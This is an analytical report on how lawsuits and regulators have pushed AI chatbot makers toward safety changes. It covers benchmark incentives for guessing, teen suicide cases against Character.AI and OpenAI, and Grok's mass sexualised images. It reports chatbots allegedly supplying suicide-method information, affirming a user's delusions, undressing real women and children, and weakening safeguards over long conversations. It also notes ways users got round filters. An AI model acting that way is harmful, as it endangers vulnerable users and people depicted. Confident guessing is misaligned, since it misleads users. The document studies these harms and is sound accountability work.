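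Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, but many tests discourage this. Suppose that a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns p points on average. The model then gains by guessing even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average becomes

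p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is above zero only if p is more than 50%. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by counting correct answers will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

### Guessing rates in fall 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. The company also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The figures for three models come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

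| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 after the deductions, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many false answers. The questions test general knowledge, so few of these errors would defame anyone. AI Overviews also draws on web pages, and a model that rarely guesses could still misread a page about a solar company.

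OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face much the same defamation law, so the law alone can hardly explain a range from 4% to 59%. The Gemini results show that a strong model can mostly avoid guessing, and that its developer has a lot of control over how often it guesses. Caution may mean fewer correct answers, since Argon answered only 48% of the questions correctly. But Carbon scored 10 points higher and still guessed far less than its rivals.

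Google is the defendant in most of these defamation cases, but the timing only weakly supports the idea that the suits made its models more careful. Wolf River, Keene and Starbuck had all sued Google by the time it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, yet that model had a guessing rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 points with the next version. Argon later brought it down to 4% on a revised test.

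Competition explains the fall at least as well. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher ranking partly to fewer invented answers. The company's overall index gives a weight of 5% to not guessing, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If Carbon had guessed as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and its other results had stayed the same, it would have lost

(50 − 11) × 0.05 ≈ 2 points

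on the index. It led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, so it would have lost first place.

The rate for OpenAI's cheaper Sol model fell from 60% to 54% between two versions released a week apart, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). But the rate for OpenAI's Astra model rose from 50% in October to 59% in November, even though the new version ranked second among all models for the share of questions it answered correctly.

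## Chatbots and suicide: families as plaintiffs

A family that blames a chatbot for a death can bring a kind of claim that courts have long recognised, since tort law protects life and health more firmly than reputation. Few of these families are rich, but the changes that followed their suits went further than blocking a name. In August 2025, OpenAI promised parental controls on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued over their son's suicide, and it introduced them 34 days later. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced safety changes on the day of the first such suit but took another 399 days to stop minors from chatting freely.

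### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. One of the company's chatbots allegedly used sexually suggestive language with him and asked whether he had a plan for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024.

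The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the case. In a motion attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they describe it as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company and say they have since represented five other families against Character.AI. Lawyers who bring many similar cases can spread the cost of investigating how a chatbot works, which a single family would struggle to pay.

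Character.AI announced its changes on the day Garcia sued. It promised to make sexual content less likely for users under 18, to remind everyone that its characters were not real people, and to notify users after an hour of use. It had also recently added a pop-up with the number of a suicide hotline. The company had almost certainly begun this work before the day of the suit. It may have known that a suit was coming, and The New York Times had presumably asked it for comment for an article about Setzer's death, published the day after Garcia sued.

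Two families in Texas sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024, and three days later the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of their children's activity.

Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Her decision did not bind other courts, but it made similar suits more promising. In September three more families sued Character.AI and Google over alleged harm to girls aged 12 to 14.

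On 29 October 2025 the company announced that by 25 November users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, in which they could discuss anything with a character. They could still use its characters in other ways, such as making videos, but the change removed the app's main feature for them and was a much deeper fix than the notices of 2024.

Other events explain the timing of that decision better than Garcia's suit does. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September, California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. However, Garcia had testified in the Senate and supported the California law, so her case probably added to the pressure from regulators and legislators.

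Garcia, several other families, Character.AI and Google told the courts in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company promised any further changes. No jury decided whether the app was defective.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents in October 2025, traces the conversations from geometry homework to his anxiety and then to suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note to his parents.

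The family found the conversations by searching his devices after he died. A family that does not look, or cannot unlock a phone, may never learn that it has a claim. The chance of a suit therefore depends partly on whether the evidence survives and relatives can find it.

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, 137 days after Adam's death. The company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day, writing that it had planned to share more after its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it not to wait. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would "soon" introduce parental controls.

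OpenAI had already made some improvements. It had released GPT-5 earlier that month and reported that the new model gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. ChatGPT also suggested breaks during very long sessions.

On 2 September OpenAI said it would introduce the parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory. The teenager's account also gets stricter content rules. If OpenAI's software detects signs of acute distress, staff review the case and can alert the parent.

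OpenAI also updated GPT-5 in early October to recognise distress better and respond more safely. In January 2026 it began estimating from people's behaviour whether they were under 18, and applying stricter settings to those it thought were. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

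| | Garcia and Character.AI | Raine and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | 237 days after the death | 137 days after the death |
| First announcement of changes | Day of the suit | Day of the suit |
| First tool for parents | 154 days after the suit | 34 days after the suit |
| Main measure based on age | 399 days after the suit | 147 days after the suit |
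| Outcome | Settlement | No judgment by early December 2026 |

### Long conversations and tests of the safeguards

A language model generates each word based on the conversation so far. At the start, its training to respond safely to suicidal messages strongly influences its replies. After hundreds of messages, the conversation may contain many examples of a different pattern, such as sympathy followed by agreement, which the model tends to continue. Developers can miss this problem if they test the model mostly on single questions.

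The law firm Edelson PC infers from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 that the company had earlier tested GPT-4o with one harmful request at a time. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in those tests, but only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers regard the difference as proof that OpenAI hid a known danger, but it could also mean that the company had only recently learned to measure the danger.

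Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose that a model answers 99.9% of messages about self-harm safely, and that each answer is independent of the others. Someone who sends 300 such messages will receive at least one unsafe answer with a probability of

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Adam sent more than 300 messages a day near the end of his life, according to the complaint, though not all were about self-harm. So a failure rate that looks tiny in a short test can matter a great deal to the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

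On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got worse results. It put 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and judged 53% of the answers harmful, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the model before the October update, and through its programming interface instead of ChatGPT. The result is reason to doubt OpenAI's early claims for GPT-5, but it does not show whether the later fix worked.

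A teenager can get round parental controls by opening another account. The Raines' lawyers point out that a Washington Post reporter got round them within minutes. They also claim that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This conflicts with OpenAI's description of the alerts it launched in September, although those alerts work only for linked accounts and only if the software detects the danger.

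None of these tests measured whether fewer users came to harm. Measuring this would require following people over time, or at least comparing similar conversations before and after each change, and OpenAI holds the data.

### Song lyrics and self-harm

The amended complaint makes the most direct comparison so far between a harm with rich plaintiffs and one without. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted works such as song lyrics and film scripts, yet OpenAI let it continue talking to Adam about suicide. They cite its refusal to supply the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, because the book was "still under copyright".

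The lawyers support this with OpenAI's written rules for its models. Until May 2024, they say, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse any request for self-harm content. OpenAI then replaced that requirement with an instruction to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved suicide and self-harm to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The lawyers contrast this with a list of content that ChatGPT had to refuse, which they say included copyrighted material.

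Parts of this argument are weak. The lawyers' extract from the rules does not mention copyright. By the lawyers' own account, the February rules also said that ChatGPT must not "encourage or enable self-harm" and had to refuse weapons instructions and targeted political manipulation. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain the whole list, because political manipulation is a diffuse harm that rarely produces a strong private plaintiff.

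The history is also disputed. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to respond to people in distress with supportive language and to withhold self-harm instructions. If that is true, ChatGPT had stopped giving flat refusals more than a year before the written rule changed.

The two kinds of refusal are less different in practice than the lawyers suggest. In the *Empire of AI* example, ChatGPT declined a request but did not end the conversation. It also declined some of Adam's requests before it complied. Copyright refusals have failed too, as tests of GPT-4 with passages from books showed in 2024. Lyrics are also much easier to filter because their wording is fixed.

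The complaint is more persuasive about what OpenAI had already detected. The company's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Even a rule that applied only above 90% would have given OpenAI 23 chances to stop the conversation or have a person review it. At the time, OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers if a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

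But acting on every alert would affect many people who are in no danger. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If software wrongly flagged 0.2% of all users each week, it would interrupt another 1.6 million people. It would also miss some real emergencies. According to the lawyers, the last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death, received a self-harm score of zero.

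Ending a conversation could also hurt a person who has nobody else to talk to. The lawyers cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and direct the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. This is much firmer than the responses Adam often received, but the recommendation as quoted does not require ChatGPT to end the conversation.

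The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse firmly when it wanted to, but weaker evidence that OpenAI chose its priorities according to who might sue.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also blamed his misuse of the platform, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

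The 100 referrals are consistent with the family's account, because the complaint describes answers in which ChatGPT suggested help and then continued with the dangerous topic. The complaint also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made. That figure alone does not show how many of the answers were harmful, so a jury would have to read the conversations.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove, but they don't necessarily defeat the claim. Under California law, the Raines have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT seems weaker, because the family's lawyers quote ChatGPT responses that suggested a way around its refusals.

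Unlike their negligence claims, the Raines' strict product liability claims also depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, which US courts have not settled.

### Coordinated suits, and claims over delusion and violence

The lawyers who had represented Garcia brought seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Four concerned people who had died, and three came from survivors who blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm. The lawyers asked for one judge to handle these cases together with the Raines'. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, although the users' lives differed.

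On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and included four later cases. The twelve cases now form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 in San Francisco. In a coordinated proceeding, each family keeps its own claim but can share evidence and expert witnesses, so differences between users that could block a class action matter less.

Coordination also causes delay. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases and blocked new motions over evidence until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines had sued first, so they probably stood to lose the most time.

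The other opponent was First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

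Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for attacks by strangers. Seven families of victims of a Canadian school shooting sued OpenAI on 29 April 2026, alleging that it had decided not to warn the police about the attacker's conversations (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The victims' relatives are unlikely to face an arbitration clause, because any dealings the victims had with ChatGPT were unrelated to the attacks. But they must show that OpenAI is responsible for someone else's crime.

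ChatGPT's medical advice has also led to lawsuits. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

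*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, and other lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father, Charbel, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the conversations with the chatbot had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and a list of forbidden words would not catch a conversation like that.

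By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, but these may represent a small share of the people with a possible claim. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He reached this by a rough calculation from the number of suicides worldwide and the share of people who use ChatGPT, so the figure does not tell us how many deaths the chatbot contributed to. If it contributed to just 1% of them, that would be

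1,500 × 52 × 0.01 = 780

deaths a year, many times the number of suits over deaths.

### What attorneys general can claim

State attorneys general can sue over a product without waiting for a bereaved family to find a lawyer. Florida's was the first to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

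The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. Their evidence includes OpenAI's description of its app as suitable for users from the age of 12 or 13. A family has to prove that ChatGPT helped cause a particular death, but under a typical consumer-protection law, a state can win by showing that the company made deceptive statements, even if it cannot connect them to any one injury.

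States can also seek penalties that don't depend on a victim's loss. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of OpenAI's gains, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court treated misleading statements to 100,000 Floridians as 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion, though a judge could count the violations differently or choose a much lower penalty. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable and to end what it calls a public nuisance. Public nuisance claims are meant for dangers to a whole community.

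A state can sue on behalf of all its residents without asking a judge to approve a class action, and OpenAI's arbitration clause does not bind it. It can therefore include harms that seldom justify a private suit. The October complaints mention poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data, alongside suicide and violence. California went further in November by suing over a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents. The state seeks civil penalties and an injunction (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

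Families can claim things that states generally cannot, mainly compensation for their own loss. The Raines want damages for the loss of Adam's companionship and for his suffering before he died, as well as punitive damages. They also want a court order to change ChatGPT. To get one under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the complaint relies on a small loss, Adam's monthly subscription to ChatGPT Plus. Parents of a child who used the free version might not be able to bring that claim.

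The states suing OpenAI have a recent example to follow. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to resolve claims by nearly every state, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The measures bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has similarly argued, in response to the states, that rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

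Nine states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users so far, while 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Most attorneys general are elected and choose their cases with voters in mind, so they are more likely to sue over harm to children than over an equally serious harm that is harder to explain.

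### Which changes the suits can explain

OpenAI was already working on mental health before the Raines sued. It had released GPT-5 and introduced break reminders, and it listed better responses to distress among its existing projects. It had probably planned parental controls too, since it promised them "soon" on the day of the suit. The suit and the accompanying press coverage most plausibly changed the schedule. Within a week of the suit, OpenAI had set a deadline, which it then met.

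Government pressure on OpenAI was also growing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed for its corporate restructuring, wrote to the company in early September 2025 about deaths linked to chatbots. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages on 16 September, the day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified in the Senate. The effect of the private suit is impossible to separate from that of the officials reacting to it.

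OpenAI launched the parental controls two weeks before the governor signed California's companion chatbot law, so the law cannot have directly caused them, though OpenAI may have anticipated it. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer helped supporters argue for the law, which gives later victims a stronger claim.

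On 14 October 2025, 49 days after the suit, Altman wrote that OpenAI had new tools and could now safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. The Raines' lawyers quoted him in an amended complaint eight days later.

The plaintiffs also objected in their complaint that GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 171 days after the suit was filed, because, it said, few people still chose it. By then GPT-4o was the subject of a dozen coordinated cases, which gave the company another reason to retire it.

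The family's list of demands went well beyond what OpenAI has adopted:

| What the Raines asked for | Known position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age verification for every user | Age estimates, with proof required only in some cases |
| Parental consent and controls for all minors | Consent required by OpenAI's terms, and controls that families can set up |
| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts for linked accounts in cases of acute distress |
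| An automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods | No announced rule |
| Refusals that users cannot circumvent | Better training and filters, without a guarantee |
| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Break reminders |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | None announced |

OpenAI has made the most progress on measures that involve parents or depend on a user's age. These measures leave most adults' use of ChatGPT unchanged, so they probably cost the company less than ending every conversation about suicide would. They also do little for the adults in the coordinated cases, who have to rely on the retrained model. An independent monitor with access to conversations that outside researchers can't see could have tested whether that model stays safe over hundreds of messages.

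## Grok's sexualised images: regulators and private suits compared

OpenAI changed ChatGPT while both bereaved parents and public officials were pressing it, so it is hard to tell which had more effect. The order of events is clearer for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. From late December 2025, X users had Grok undress women and children in photographs on a huge scale. X restricted the feature twice in January 2026, both times after regulators had intervened and before the first known lawsuit. In March, however, a Dutch nonprofit won the first court order against xAI over the images through a private suit.

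### How many images Grok made

Grok came to X in December 2024, at first only for paying users. They could tag the chatbot's account in a post and get an altered picture as a public reply. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that, according to people suing xAI, users quickly began to send prompts such as "Remove her clothes". X opened image generation to everyone a year later, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say Grok began to produce hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images around that time. One woman from Ohio posted a photo on 1 January and says Grok published at least six altered versions of it over the next two days.

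The New York Times (2026) made a conservative estimate that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Its count covered nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also tested GPT-5, covered the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January and included men and children. It took a sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help classify them, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains. The software marked 12,995 as sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to the roughly 4.62 million images Grok had posted:

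12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample this large, sampling error would change the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. Errors in deciding which images count as sexualised could change it much more. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

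The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on 15 January. If the sample was typical, about 6,700 such images were still accessible on X that day.

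### What came before each restriction

India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice on 2 January and gave it 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation (Ofcom, 2026). By 9 January, X had limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026), which reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not stop subscribers from making them.

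On 14 January X announced a second restriction, a filter that would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The filter covered a whole type of request, so it was broader than ChatGPT's list of blocked names. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York the next day. She alleged that Grok had made sexual images of her, including one based on a photo of her at 14.

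| Date in 2026 | Public enforcers | Private plaintiffs | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's notice | | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | | Images limited to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens his | | Block on undressing real people |
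| 15 January | | St. Clair sues | |
| 20 January | | | Stricter safeguards, according to xAI |
| 23 January | | First proposed class action | |
| 26 January | European Commission opens its investigation | | |
| 26 March | | Dutch nonprofit wins an injunction | |

St. Clair's suit cannot have prompted the first two changes, although the threat of one might have. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she says she had asked publicly and privately for the images to be taken down. Her lawyers may also have written to xAI before they sued. The safeguards of 20 January came five days after her complaint, so her suit could have contributed to them.

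The European Commission acted too late to have caused any of the January changes. It is unclear whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, influenced them. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that X made its changes shortly after Bonta announced his investigation. But both happened on 14 January, and X's engineers had probably started work before then.

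The places where X applied its restrictions are better evidence of public law's influence. Worldwide, it blocked edits to images of real people, but it blocked newly generated images of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In Britain, X said it was complying with a law against creating such deepfakes, TechSpot reported. If X had mainly feared American plaintiffs, it would have had good reason to apply the stricter rule in the United States too. The Take It Down Act did not require US platforms to remove such images until May.

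Bad press could also explain the timing, because newspapers around the world were covering the images in the same weeks. But many of the regulators learned of the problem from that coverage, so the effect of the press is difficult to separate from that of the regulators.

### What still got through

TechSpot reported that The Verge found people in Britain could still use free accounts to undress real women in images after the 14 January announcement. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

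In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the restrictions (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). Some of those images may predate the restrictions, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of a filter that still failed in June.

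None of these tests gives a failure rate comparable with CCDH's count, so we know that the filter let some through but not how much it reduced the number of images. Ofcom could have better information, because its researchers tested X and Grok in February and March from accounts they controlled, but it does not appear to have published the results.

### The Dutch nonprofit's injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. It sent xAI and X a formal notice on 4 February and won an injunction from the Amsterdam District Court 50 days later (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). The court ordered xAI to stop making sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok while the violations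 continued.

xAI had told Offlimits on 9 March that Grok could no longer produce such images. On the same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video back, with no check on consent. That was enough to give the court reasonable doubt about the safeguards. Offlimits did not have to show how often they failed, which would have been very hard for an outsider.

The court also rejected xAI's argument that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. xAI designed and controlled Grok, so it was the party that could prevent the images. The judges relied on European data protection law for the pictures of real people and on general Dutch civil law for child abuse material.

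Dutch law let Offlimits sue to protect other people with similar interests (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). No victim had to give her name, hire a lawyer or prove how an image had harmed her. A victims' fund supported the case. Legal rules that allow such suits can combine thousands of weak claims into one fairly strong one.

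The order's practical effect is less certain. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live, xAI must switch the function off everywhere. This is the winning side's interpretation, and the ban itself protects only people in the Netherlands. The penalty is €100,000 a day up to a maximum of €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of £2 billion, even a 5% chance of the maximum fine would be an expected penalty of

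0.05 × 0.10 × £2 billion = £10 million

which is more than the whole Dutch penalty.

Ofcom also could not investigate xAI, which built the generator, but only X, the network on which the pictures spread. Offlimits sued both in the Dutch case. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. The British law covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that produce pornography, and many chatbots fall at least partly outside it (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

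### Why the American victims were weak plaintiffs

Most of the people in these pictures had suffered more serious harm than a publisher whose lyrics appear in a chat, but were in a much worse position to sue. The first proposed class action began on 23 January, and four people are now bringing it under pseudonyms. Three of them use X and reported the images there. The same reporting channel had produced no removals in the Michigan audit.

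Suing could expose the women to more attention. In May xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names. The judge, Casey Pitts, refused on 30 July because he found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026). Women deciding in January whether to sue could not have known that they would be allowed to stay anonymous, and the dispute took up months of their lawyers' time.

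X's terms of service send disputes to courts in northern Texas. xAI argued that the three X users had accepted this by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had no screenshot of the sign-up screens. One plaintiff had opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of courts was "a form of judge shopping", because the company's headquarters are in another district.

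Judges disagree about these clauses. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), a California judge sent a user's case to Texas after the user filed no objection. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that another court, in a privacy suit against xAI, found the notice of Grok's terms too faint to bind the user. In late September, Pitts refused to move or pause the deepfake case (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). By then, the plaintiffs had been in court for eight months without a decision on whether xAI had done anything wrong.

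xAI moved St. Clair's case to federal court and sued her in Texas over its user agreement, according to Baldocchi in *Defective by Design*. It did so even though she was famous and had a well-known law firm. The risk of being sued in return could deter someone with less money from filing a case at all.

It is also unclear whether Section 230 protects xAI, because the law does not cover content that a platform helped to create. xAI can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that Grok is a tool like any photo editor. The plaintiffs can answer that Grok drew the naked body and posted the result from its own account. Their argument seems stronger, and Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, has said that it does not cover a chatbot's own output. But no higher court appears to have settled the question, so a lawyer working for a share of the winnings has to consider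 that the case could fail on this point.

A class action would spread these costs if the judge allowed one. X's records should make it fairly easy to find people who posted a photo and had it altered in the replies, but finding everyone whose picture a stranger uploaded would be much harder. Class members may also have accepted different versions of the terms.

Together the claims could still be expensive for xAI. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing before its stock market listing. That is about €150 for each of CCDH's three million images, though the estimate may include other disputes.

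### The cases in late 2026

No regulator had fined X or xAI over the images by early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open after almost 11 months, with no provisional decision. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom had also found a fault separate from Grok's images, which let some accounts see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it, without being fined.

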